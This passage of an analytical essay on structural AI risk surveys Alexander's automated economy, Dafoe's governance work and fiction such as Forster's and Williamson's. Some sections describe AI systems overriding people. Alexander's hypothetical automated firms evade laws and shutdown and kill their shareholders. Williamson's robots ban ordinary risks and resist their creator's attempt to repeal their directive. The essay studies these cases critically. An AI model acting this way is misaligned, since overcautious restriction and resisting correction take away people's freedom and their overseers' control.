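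Alexander thought four things had kept such traps from destroying everything people value, and that technology would weaken all four. One is a temporary surplus. He compared the present to the time just after a dead whale lands on the seabed, when the creatures that find it have more food than they can eat. Minds that could copy themselves would quickly use up any surplus. Another is the body's limits. A slave owner who starved his slaves or kept them awake would get less work out of them, but a machine needs neither food nor sleep.

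Competition also often rewards firms for giving people what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please its American customers and offer terms that Ethiopian workers will accept. Once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, the planter no longer needs the workers, and nothing in the competition protects them. The robot harms them even though it works exactly as the planter hoped. A commenter on Armstrong's post went further, suggesting that the things people value are safe only until the economy is fully automated, because until then human productivity depends on those things.

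Finally, people can coordinate through governments, guilds, customs and friendships. Alexander worried that new technology was letting people sell things in ways no government could trace or stop. He also thought a superintelligence would be more powerful than everyone else combined, so it could ignore any agreement they made.

Armstrong doubted that competition has to destroy everything. In his example, if a political party wins the most votes with 80% fluff and 20% substance, competition pushes parties towards that mix but no further. Someone replied that a society has less leeway than a party, because a more ruthless society can overrun it. Armstrong answered that ruthlessly efficient societies would also need to be highly coordinated, which might push them in other directions.

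Alexander's remedy was a superintelligence that shares human values and gets so far ahead that it can permanently suppress all competition. He had considered monarchy, since a king in theory competes with nobody, but the king might turn out to be a Stalin, and even a well-run kingdom would have to keep up with its neighbours. The machine he wanted would be a singleton, with the usual drawback that nobody could correct the mistake if its makers got its values wrong.

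### How far a little unselfishness goes

A blogger who writes as Artir replied on Nintil that most of these traps hold only if people are completely selfish. If they are 95% selfish, and have contracts, courts and customs to help them, they can usually escape. He pointed out that the United States does not invade Canada or Mexico, though neither keeps an army that could stop it. Staff at PayPal worked 100-hour weeks to beat a rival, X.com, until the two companies merged in 2000. Research he cited found no race to the bottom among countries on air pollution, but some sign of one on job protection.

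Artir proposed that the fish farmers sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. A farmer risks nothing by signing, and gains $700 a month if the others do too. Once the contract takes effect, a court fines anyone who switches off a filter. A stubborn farmer might refuse to sign unless the others paid him, and the court would then have to decide whether he had a right to pollute the lake in the first place.

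In this example the court matters more than the unselfishness. A filter costs $300 and saves 1,000 farms $1 each. If a farmer who is 95% selfish values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, a filter is worth about $51 to him, so he won't buy one on his own. He would buy one only if he valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents. A little unselfishness may still matter a great deal, because it helps people set up fair courts and keep them fair. But a court also needs authority over everyone on the lake, and no court has such authority over rival states.

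Artir conceded that a world of emulations, or a superintelligence with bad aims, would be a different problem, and he left both unsolved. His reply is therefore much stronger about the present than about the futures that worried Alexander most. He also suggested that if a few capitalists came to own all the robots, they would be so rich that giving away a tiny fraction of their wealth might make life very good for everyone else. The arithmetic is plausible, but everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity, much as in Kaczynski's picture of an elite of soft-hearted liberals.

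### The battery company

Alexander first described an economy without people in his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Many readers questioned the idea, so he set it out more fully in a later post, *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which Kulveit and colleagues later cited.

Alexander called it "inspired by" Nick Land, and added that he might be misinterpreting Land. Land taught philosophy at Warwick University in the 1990s and belonged to a group there that produced accelerationism. Spike Art Magazine describes this as the idea that technology and capitalism drive each other in a feedback loop that ends in either rapture or rupture. As Alexander understood him, Land thought the economy was acquiring a sort of awareness, and that growth would come to dominate everything else. Land welcomed this, but Alexander was appalled and thought Land had confused a maximally efficient economy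 with God.

Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology can improve human life. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but nearly everyone involved wants the money for something else.

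Then the company replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying them and keeping the best. It replaces the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses better than he did. Each change raises profits, so shareholders who care about their pensions have good reason to approve. Next, a venture capital fund run by an algorithm buys the company. Its batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials from one automated firm to another, and the mother no longer has a part in the process either.

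If the same thing happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated firms that sold only to one another. They would open mines, build roads and perhaps settle other planets, and the usual statistics would show healthy growth. Alexander called such an economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

Alexander thought that companies without managers were already appearing. The DAO, a new investment fund on the Ethereum network, had no leader and used a program to allocate money according to its members' votes. If someone combined such a fund with a program that was good at picking investments, people could send it money and get more back without any human making a decision. It would also have an advantage over Wall Street because it would not have to pay fund managers large sums.

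Within three weeks of Alexander's essay, someone used a flaw in the DAO's program to take about a third of its money. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to rewrite their shared records so that investors could get the money back. So people could still overrule the program, at least while the fund was small and most of them wanted the same thing.

### Who is left to buy and to own

Alexander also described how part of the economy could run without outside customers. In his example, one company uses steel to make mining robots, which it will sell for money or for cheap enough steel. Another uses mining robots to make steel, which it will sell for money or for cheap enough robots. The two can trade with each other indefinitely.

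As an invented example, suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. Ten robots then produce enough steel for twelve, and after 100 generations there are about 830 million robots, if the ore and energy last. Neither company has disobeyed anyone, and both have a reliable customer and growing sales, even if nobody else wants steel or robots.

Alexander mentioned a much smaller loop that had formed by accident in 2011. Two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs. One program always set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other always set its price about 27% above the first's. Each program followed its owner's rule, and together they raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. The price came down after somebody noticed.

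Alexander then gave a good reason to doubt that a whole economy would end up like this. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other customers. Later companies supplied those companies, and others supplied the suppliers, so even a steelworks several steps removed from consumers exists because people want things like cars. A very rich person could pay for a closed loop of steel and robots, but would have no reason to want one. Companies would not finance one either, since no customer wants it. Unless a loop forms by accident, the economy should go on serving human demand.

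He applied the same reasoning to ownership. The battery company may belong to a fund that belongs to another fund, but people put up the original money, so the chain of ownership should end with them. Alexander called them "the stockholders of last resort". He was not certain, and asked his readers whether this was right.

It is mostly right, but there are exceptions. A foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, for example, and nobody owns the foundation, which spends much of its income on scientific research. Alexander imagined a similar case, in which a philanthropist sets up an automated charity to support mathematics. If the charity held 0.1% of all money, he reasoned, the other 99.9% of the economy would still serve people.

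That is true only while the shares stay the same. A small share can become a large one, as in Bostrom's case of groups that save at different rates. If the charity's wealth grew by 4% a year and people's by 2%, the charity would own half of everything after about 356 years.

The argument also leaves open how many people remain, since one person who owned every share in the world would still be a human shareholder. A reader named Graeme had argued in a comment on Alexander's review that there would still be human consumers. He supposed that AI might make 6.999 billion people obsolete within a couple of years, but reasoned that a few million exceptionally wealthy people, who had owned the first AIs, would still buy things. This counts against an economy without people, but it would do little for the 6.999 billion.

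Alexander hoped that governments and charities would give every citizen a few shares. He thought the result would be really good for a time, if rather wasteful, because the economy could grow far faster than the number of people it was meant to serve. Some companies already bring water from particular glaciers to very rich customers, and he imagined companies doing the same with glaciers on Pluto.

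### A hundred firms, each slightly wrong

Alexander could see people dropping out of the economy mainly through many small errors. There might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the people it ultimately serves. If each layer's goals differ slightly from those of the layer it serves, the hundredth could be doing something very different from what anyone intended.

Suppose each layer keeps 98% of the purpose of the one before. After 100 layers, about 13% of the original purpose remains (0.98^100). If each layer kept 99.9%, about 90% would remain. If each layer kept 98% but someone compared every tenth layer with what people originally wanted and corrected it, the purpose would never fall below about 82% (0.98^10).

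Customers already do some of this checking, because a steelworks whose steel is too weak for batteries loses the battery company's business. But each company checks only for what it needs. The battery company can tell whether the steel is strong enough, and has little reason to ask whether the world needs another truck to carry ore to another steelworks. An owner could ask, but an owner who keeps stopping to ask may lose to one who does not, as Peter McCluskey argued about firms run by emulations.

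Alexander thought there might already be signs of this kind of drift. Some people were considering spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, to profit from the tiny delay before prices in one city reach the other. He could not tell whose needs this served, or how much of an economy could consist of such activity.

This is the argument in the essay most relevant to controllable machines, because every company in the chain does almost exactly what its owner wants. An inspector who looked at any one company would find little wrong.

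### Where the essay gives up control

In the third part of the essay, Alexander stopped assuming that automated companies would do what their owners wanted. He wrote that companies already use loopholes or take over regulators to get round laws that reduce their profits. Automated companies would have only the scruples that someone had programmed into them. Restraining them would therefore change from a political problem into the unsolved scientific problem then called Friendly AI, which was how to build a machine whose aims are good for humanity.

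He also thought such companies might be almost impossible to shut down. If a government banned Uber, a programmer could write a ride-sharing app that took payment in bitcoin and used part of its income to pay anyone who lent it computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the app it would have to arrest every driver and passenger.

Building in a duty to obey the law might not help. If Brazil outlawed paving over the Amazon rainforest, a sufficiently intelligent company that stood to profit from it would look for a loophole and find one. Reliably building robot companies with no wish to cheat, as Moravec imagined, would mean solving the Friendly AI problem.

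A company told to maximise shareholder value might even kill its shareholders if other automated companies would invest in their place. It would be following its instructions literally, but no shareholder meant that, so it would not be aligned with them in Christiano's sense. From this point on, Alexander's essay is about misaligned machines, and only the earlier parts help to explain how obedient ones could do harm.

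Alexander did not expect any of this to happen. He thought a superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab" and transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it. The ascended economy was his guess at what would follow if Hanson was right that growth would be fast and intelligence would not suddenly explode, but wrong that humanlike emulations would do much of the work. So far, AI has spread through ordinary businesses over several years without such an explosion, which is closer to those conditions than to the future Alexander expected.

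### Workers who think only about work

In his review of *The Age of Em*, Alexander described a bleaker version of the economy, in which no humans are left because keeping them is inefficient. But later in the review he granted that people might survive in Amish-like enclaves, living comfortably on their investments while the automated economy left them alone. He thought this would be much better than we have any right to expect.

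Alexander was more pessimistic about the ems. Hanson had suggested that employers could make minor tweaks to an em's mind, perhaps including ones that reduced its interest in sex. Alexander, a psychiatrist, observed that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already does this, and he expected employers to go much further. Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, and the main reasons for caution are addiction and damage to health. Neither would matter much to an employer who could apply the drug's effect to one part of a simulated brain, increase the dose whenever the em's mind wandered, and reload the em from a backup if anything went wrong.

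Employers might also control the part of the brain that produces feelings of reward. Alexander considered this worse than slavery, because a slave can at least want something the owner does not. These workers would never think, or want to think, about anything except their task. He saw almost no interesting difference between a world of these ems and an economy of machines, even if the ems were conscious.

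Here the employer has complete control, and that control causes the harm. Unlike the employers Caplan expected, Alexander's would not need threats, and their workers might be perfectly content.

He also doubted that emulation would come first. He complained that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, and had relied instead on informal conversations with a few of them. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when emulation might be possible. Alexander added that engineers usually build a machine before they understand the biology. They made cars without imitating muscles, while researchers trying to simulate a tiny worm were still struggling to make it wriggle. He expected the first human-level machines to be designed AI, and wholly inhuman, and he has been right so far about the order of events.

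Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. He was pleased that Alexander accepted nearly everything in the book about what would happen if cheap ems arrived first. They disagreed about how likely that was and how much such a world would be worth. Hanson thought Alexander valued leisure so highly that he saw no moral worth in people absorbed in their work. He found this ironic because Alexander wrote long, careful essays on top of a demanding full-time job, and many copies of him, more or less as he was, would be in demand in an em economy.

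This does not quite answer Alexander's objection, which was to employers making people unable to think about anything but work, not to people working hard. His own essays are a good example of what might disappear. An employer who copied him to treat patients could consider an evening spent writing about Nick Land a waste of computing hardware.

Hanson had a better argument about what makes workers productive. People who take breaks get more done, and this does not seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build friendships and understand office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep such ties. These habits survived because they were useful to our ancestors, so Hanson expected employers to repair and adapt them rather than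 remove them.

He limited this claim to the early em era and gave no assurances about the long term. One of his readers explained why it might not hold for long. If a company found one small change that let an em do the same work with 10% less computing power, without redesigning the mind from scratch, copies of that em could take over a whole industry. The researchers who found it could collect part of the copies' wages as a licence fee, which would give others a strong reason to look for the next saving.

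## Structural risk in the first AI governance agendas

By early 2019 nearly 20 governments had national plans for AI. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe observed that analysts mostly sorted AI's dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses one for a bad purpose. Neither category covers a firm's owner who replaces her staff with obedient machines because her competitors have done so, since the machines work properly and she means no harm. Dafoe, a political scientist who directed Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, worked towards a category for such cases between 2015 and 2019, though he and his co-authors used it mainly to think about war.

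### Competition and technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims. Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) defended a version of the view and proposed a mechanism for it, military-economic adaptationism. Societies can choose their machines and institutions, but one whose choices leave it poorer or weaker than its neighbours may lose land or trade to them, or copy them to avoid this. The arrangements that last are therefore mostly those that compete well, whether or not people like them.

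Japan's history shows how military competition can push a country to change. From the 1630s its rulers kept out most foreigners, and its weapons changed little for two centuries. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand access to its ports. Within 25 years Japan had railways and a conscript army, and the samurai had lost their stipends and the right to wear swords. Japan's leaders made these changes without orders from any foreign power, because they had seen European navies defeat China and feared the same would happen to them.

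Dafoe thought that technological determinists and their critics could both be right, depending on the scale. Laws, customers and engineers' tastes visibly shape a technology in one country over ten years. But over centuries and across many countries, competition eliminates the societies whose choices made them weak, or forces them to change.

The mechanism is only as strong as the competition that drives it. Few states have disappeared through conquest since 1945, and a rich country can give its workers long holidays for decades. Unlike Bostrom's 2004 argument about selection against what we value, Dafoe's theory does not depend on copied minds, but the pressure it predicts is also weaker and slower.

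### The fourth risk in the 2018 agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out a research agenda for a field that barely existed. He divided the agenda into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a new city. Research on the "technical landscape" is like studying the price and strength of steel. Research on "AI politics" is like studying what developers, residents and businesses each want, and how they might harm one another. Research on "ideal governance" is like working out the master plan they would agree on if they could cooperate.

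Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophe. First, lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to dislodge. Second, AI could lead to war between great powers. Third, people could build vastly capable machines whose aims conflict with human values. The fourth is "systematic value erosion from competition", in which actors repeatedly face a steep trade-off between pursuing what they ultimately value and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth. Dafoe wrote that this danger applies "even if we escape the previous three acute risks".

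Small concessions can add up when competition is repeated. If each round leads a government to give up 5% of what remains of whatever it set out to protect, no single concession looks decisive, but only about 36% is left after 20 rounds (0.95^20).

Value erosion is the trap in Alexander's essays, restated for political scientists. In Dafoe's scenario, people have already escaped other risks, including misaligned AI, so value erosion can happen even after somebody has solved the control problem. But Dafoe did not develop the idea much. He devoted separate pages to surveillance and repression, international security and AI safety, but none of his section headings concerns value erosion. He comes closest when he discusses technology races, in which competitors sacrifice safety, accountability or democracy to get ahead.

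Most early work on AI safety dealt with accidents, meaning unwanted results from a particular system. In his discussion of safety, Dafoe contrasted these with "AI systemic risks", which emerge from many agents competing and cooperating, and called this perspective relatively neglected. He also compared AI safety to the much older problem of making the profit motive serve the public. Enron misled people with its accounts and Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, even though both firms employed plenty of people with common sense and had regulators about as intelligent as they were. Regulators of advanced AI may be less intelligent than the systems they oversee.

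### What governments would need besides control

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn drafted *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) in 2016 and had revised it into its later form by 2018. They asked what else good policy would require, and in which direction the arrival of superintelligence should move people's policies, wherever those people started. They did not try to settle how equal or free a society should be.

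The answer was a list of twelve requirements, only one of which is mainly about getting machines to behave as intended. Several others concern what people could do to one another with machines that obey. A country that protects digital workers from mistreatment might lose business to one that does not. Automated police and surveillance might let a regime stay in power without the support of the public or even the wider elite, and so keep more of the national income for itself.

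Bostrom and colleagues also worried about consent. Suppose a company owns a machine so good at argument that almost anyone will accept almost any deal it offers. The machine obeys its owner and every customer signs willingly, but the signature no longer shows that the customer has made much of a choice. They suggested that such a deal might count as consensual only if the customer had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian had approved it. Moravec's retired voters could have used such a guardian against his psychologically gifted robot companies, but they would then have depended on whoever supplied it.

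A similar question arose about voting. If machines understood people's wishes and served them better than voters could, political participation might keep some value of its own, or it might come to seem "quaint and perverse" because it only made outcomes worse. This framing gives little attention to one of the main uses of a vote, which is to dismiss a government that has stopped serving the public. A machine that knows exactly what citizens want is not much help to them if the person who controls it does not care.

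Bostrom and colleagues were more hopeful about money. As in *Superintelligence*, they argued that a rich enough world could support everyone with a small share of its output. They calculated that 5% would give each person $40,000 a year once the world economy had grown 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 size, or roughly six doublings. In a world that rich, it might matter little whether the winners gave away 1% or 10%, as long as they gave something. They called this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

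Value erosion could threaten even this minimum, because the generous competitor grows more slowly, but the effect depends on the size of the gift. Under the very harsh assumption that every 1% of output a country gives away lowers its annual growth by one percentage point, a country that gives 0.1% would take about 700 years to fall to half the size of an otherwise identical rival, while one that gives 5% would take 14 years. A country could therefore keep making a tiny gift for a long time under fierce competition, but its economy would have to be rich enough for a tiny gift to be sufficient.

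The paper advised agreeing early to share the wealth from AI, while nobody knows who will win. Most people would give up a small chance of enormous wealth for the certainty of being comfortable. Such an agreement requires less ignorance than the insurance market that Korinek and Stiglitz imagined, because people can know that AI is coming as long as they don't know which firm or country will profit. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and others proposed a "Windfall Clause", by which AI firms would promise in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits. Somebody would still have to enforce that promise against a firm that had become immensely rich.

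### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe named structural risk in an article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. They argued that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm, where they find a careless engineer or a malicious user. These people then recommend better training, ethical guidelines or punishment. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view, the chain of causes is often much longer, and governments could intervene earlier.

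The article's historical example was the railways of 1914. On one well-known account, European armies depended on timetables so tightly interlocked that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited to see whether its neighbour was bluffing risked being caught unprepared. Historians still dispute how much this contributed to the war, but it illustrates the kind of cause the article was about, in which the trains ran as designed and many of the governments using them believed they were defending themselves.

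Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set off the avalanche. If 100 skiers cross a slope and each has a 2% chance of starting a slide, the chance of at least one slide is about 87%. Teaching one skier never to make a mistake barely changes that figure. Making the slope gentle enough to cut each skier's chance to 0.2% would lower it to about 18%. Risk is structural, in their sense, to the extent that changing one participant, such as the careful skier or the firm owner who keeps her staff, leaves it much as it was.

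AI can raise the risk of war by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines, and its rival has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of the rival finding all ten is about 0.1%, so the country could almost certainly retaliate. If AI analysis of sensor data raises the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of finding all ten rises to about 35%. In a crisis, the country with the submarines would then have a reason to use its missiles before it loses them, and its rival would know this. The war that follows might involve no autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were unsure how plausible this was. They saw a similar pressure in cyber conflict, where a state that fears attack has a reason to break into other states' networks first.

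The pressures on people also affect the AI they build. In March 2018 an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Investigators reported that the car had detected her in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision. Uber's engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that a car that braked too often would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Hiring more or better engineers might have helped, but it would not have removed these reasons for turning off the brake.

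Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change such incentives for every firm at once, although regulators often lack money and expertise. No authority has comparable power over states. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that his country would probably go down the path of autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". A general who understands the dangers well can still think this way. The article therefore recommended building international norms and institutions while relations were fairly calm, and bringing in historians and social scientists, who often study outcomes that nobody intended. It cited the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2002, as a partial success.

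### Whether it is a category at all

The Uber crash also shows why the category is hard to define, since the crash involved poor design and an inattentive driver as well as bad incentives. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, in November 2019, found that the software had never correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone.

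*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, tries to deal with such cases by treating structure as a perspective from which one can ask about the incentives behind any harm. On this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed. The post also recognizes purer cases of structural risk that need neither malice nor incompetence, such as the one described in the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

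One of its authors later doubted even this much. In the comments, he wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture of all three. Someone could reserve "structural" for harms that come mostly from incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means, and he now found the abstraction more confusing than useful. The discussion also included a scale borrowed from law, running from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Uber's decision about the brake falls somewhere in the middle of that scale, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes it well.

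The objection is a good one against anyone who wants to sort risks into categories and count them. It is much weaker against the cases in which machines obey, because the writer has already ruled out malfunction, and usually malice too, which leaves mostly incentives to explain the harm. The legal scale is also of little use for the firm owner. She may know that her workers will suffer, but a different decision by her would not have saved their jobs for long.

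Later lists of AI risks have kept the idea but given it little attention. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risk alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It defines structural harms almost as the 2019 article does, as harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented. It focuses on misuse and misalignment instead, partly because structural problems tend to need new institutions, which an AI developer cannot create alone.

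The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the word "systemic" instead of "structural". Its January 2025 edition applied the term to risks involving labour markets, market concentration and privacy, among others. The February 2026 edition kept labour markets and added human autonomy, meaning mainly how relying on AI affects people's judgement and choices. The 2025 edition also described people gradually ceasing to oversee important decisions because they trust the machines or cannot keep up with them. It classed this as loss of control, under "malfunctions", although it can happen without any malfunction. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whatever its cause, so a terrorist's misuse of a chatbot can count.

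### War before livelihoods

The early governance papers were mostly about conflict between states. Dafoe studied war for years before he turned to AI, and his 2012 dissertation was about how leaders' concern for their reputation affects war. The readings he recommended in 2018 included Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which examines how AI might affect military power. Horowitz thought AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine than any particular weapon. If so, its effects on armies may be a fairly small part of its overall effects.

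The 2018 agenda has about five pages on domestic politics and nearly seven on international security, but the difference in depth is greater. On security, Dafoe listed six conditions that would make cooperation on AI more likely, such as rules whose violation others can quickly detect. He also compared four kinds of international body, from one that only sets safety standards to one that has a monopoly on developing the technology. He wrote two sentences on how inequality affects forms of government, in which he told researchers to review the existing literature. The 2019 article covers the replacement of workers in a single clause, between mentions of monopolies and privacy.

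This emphasis makes sense because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, and Dafoe had said at the outset that he would concentrate on extreme risks. He also thought that questions about inequality, jobs and public opinion mattered less if human-level AI arrived within ten years. But a short timeline arguably makes some of those questions more urgent, because people have less time to acquire shares, pass a tax or secure their rights before they lose their bargaining power.

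The agenda contains most of the material for an argument about ordinary people. Dafoe wrote that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of officers and soldiers. He also foresaw the kind of tax competition that weakened Moravec's plan. He asked whether a global tax system could stop it, and whether AI firms might be too tied to one place to leave, in which case a single country could tax them.

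Dafoe's 2015 theory of selection among states could have connected value erosion, repression and the loss of work, which he treated as separate topics in 2018. If military and economic competition decides which institutions last, and people owe some of their rights to their usefulness, as Harari had argued in 2016, then automation could turn that competition against those rights. Harari had no theory of selection among states. Dafoe returned to the effect of competition on how states are organised internally in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), written with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel.

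## Fiction in which machines serve people into helplessness

Early governance researchers wrote mostly about war and power, and economists about wages. Novelists and film-makers had already imagined people who are worse off because machines keep them safe, fed and comfortable.

People served by machines could be worse off in several ways. Suppose a woman owns a robot that cooks perfectly. She may lose competence, so that after ten years she cannot cook when the robot breaks down. She may lose freedom, because the robot keeps her away from the sharp knives. Or she may lose purpose. She can still cook and nobody stops her, but her family prefers the robot's food and she no longer sees a reason to. A spare robot would make up for her lost competence, but it would not restore her freedom or purpose.

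A story about collapse shows that one is conceivable, but it is no evidence that one would happen, because the author decides how everything turns out. The science fiction writer Jack Williamson told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that a writer may choose the least probable event over the most probable because it is less expected. Readers can still examine the sequence of steps in a story and look for weak ones.

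### A Machine that nobody can mend

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined humanity living underground, each person alone in a small hexagonal room. Vashti, who lectures on music, presses buttons for food, baths, literature and her bed, and knows several thousand people, mostly through a screen. If she doesn't know which button to press, she looks it up in the Book of the Machine. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, wants to see the stars from the Earth's surface. He builds up his strength by pacing a railway platform and holding his pillow at arm's length, then climbs out through an old ventilation shaft. The Machine's repair system, a set of long white worms, drags him back.

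In the following years the authorities abolish the respirators that people need outside. Only a few lecturers complain, and they soon find that they can put together a perfectly good lecture on the sea from older ones. Each worker comes to know his own duties better but understands less of what his neighbour does. The engineers who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them.

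Then the music develops a sighing noise. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to go to the Central Committee, but she learns that complaints can reach it only through the committee she is complaining about. She comes to hear the sigh as part of the tune, and people also get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. When the beds stop appearing, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. Communications fail, then light and air, and Vashti and Kuno die together in the ruins.

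The Machine has no obvious aims of its own. Kuno complains that people built it "to do our will" and can no longer make it do so, but nobody in the story understands it well enough to give it a useful order. Even the Central Committee only announces changes that it did not cause. Fleets of empty airships keep crossing the sky because running them is easier than stopping them, much like the pointless trade in Alexander's automated economy.

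Forster's story resembles the first branch of Kaczynski's argument, in which people depend on machines too much to turn them off, but it came 86 years earlier and is in one respect fuller. Vashti cannot judge the Machine's results, because her standards fall along with the service, or put someone else in charge of it, because there is only one committee. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads the story as partly about people's shrinking ability to imagine a different reality and share it with others. This loss would help explain why nobody prepares for the Machine to fail.

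People do lose skills when machines take over. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France flight over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. All 228 people on board died. Investigators then recommended more practice in flying by hand. People normally try to fix the problem after such a warning, whereas Forster's characters get many warnings and ignore them all.

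His plot also depends on two things besides comfort. First, the authorities kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, refuse to let Kuno become a father, and punish rebels by exposing them to the outside air. Without this cruelty there would be more people like Kuno, so the story doesn't show that comfort alone would make everyone helpless. Second, a single Machine serves the whole world. If Sumatra had its own power station, its engineers could have gone to help France, or at least kept their own lights on.

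### Robots that forbid all risk

In Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, a man named Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. A rival shop opens, run by sleek black robots from a distant planet. These "humanoids" follow a Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", and offer every household a free trial. By the end of the next day, one of Underhill's salesmen has quit because his new humanoid told him he didn't need to work, a customer wants her money back, and the bank has refused Underhill another loan. A humanoid politely asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its services. It suggests that he consult a lawyer, but his lodger's lawyers are already going out of business.

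So far the humanoids have forced nobody to do anything. They say they are incapable of crime, and they have deposited money at the bank to cover their debts. Underhill is losing his livelihood to them even though they keep the law, because his customers, staff and bank all prefer them. His position is much like that of the owner of one of the hundred firms whose competitors have automated, and it is a difficulty for Hanson's view that people could live safely among law-abiding machines.

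Then the humanoids begin to forbid things. They consider driving too dangerous for people, and plan to supervise everyone so closely that police will be unnecessary. Eventually they ban anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", as Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* puts it. The lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented them. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, he fled his own planet because they made people there miserable and he could not stop them. He builds a device to switch off the Prime Directive, but it fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and afterwards he accepts that a tumour had caused his hostility to them. In a passage that Galaxy Press quotes, the terrified Underhill tells a humanoid that he is perfectly happy, so it need not operate on him.

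The trouble comes from the wording of the directive, which requires the robots to obey and protect people but does not specify how much danger a person may choose to accept. Suppose a man wants to prune a tree and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling. A sensible servant would hold the ladder, but a humanoid would take it away, because the directive makes no exception for small risks. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* presents the story as an example of science fiction writers commenting on one another's work. Isaac Asimov had set out the laws for his robots five years before the story, and those laws also put human safety ahead of human orders.

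Only the early part of this story is about controllable machines. Sledge wrote the directive, and the humanoids follow it faithfully. But when he changes his mind and tries to repeal it, they stop him, because repealing it would expose people to harm. By then they are not aligned in Christiano's sense, since they are no longer trying to do what Sledge or anybody else wants. Nobody controls them, just as nobody controls Alexander's company, which kills its shareholders while following its instructions exactly.

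The earlier part would work just as well with machines that took orders. People could also impose the restrictions on one another. Suppose insurers found that machines drive far more safely than people, and charged $20,000 a year to anyone who still drove. Most people would stop driving, although no robot had forbidden it. McCaffery suggested to Williamson that the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes a constraint, even a seat belt, and Williamson agreed.

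Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War. He told McCaffery that it grew out of the feeling, so soon after the atomic bomb, that technologies developed with the best intentions might turn out disastrously. In his notes, he described its theme as the perfect machine proving perfectly destructive. Much later he traced its emotional force to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, and kept him in his crib for too long. He felt trapped by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them".

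This may be why the humanoids are so hard to fight. They are gentle and attentive, and many people welcome them. Williamson first planned to end the sequel, *The Humanoids*, with everyone brainwashed, and to tell that ending from the viewpoint of people who now believed they were happy. He gave the published novel a different ending, and said that no two reviewers read it the same way. Either ending would make it difficult to judge the humanoids by asking people how they felt, because some would have had the operation and others, like Underhill, would be afraid of it.

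### Two kinds of obedience on the Axiom

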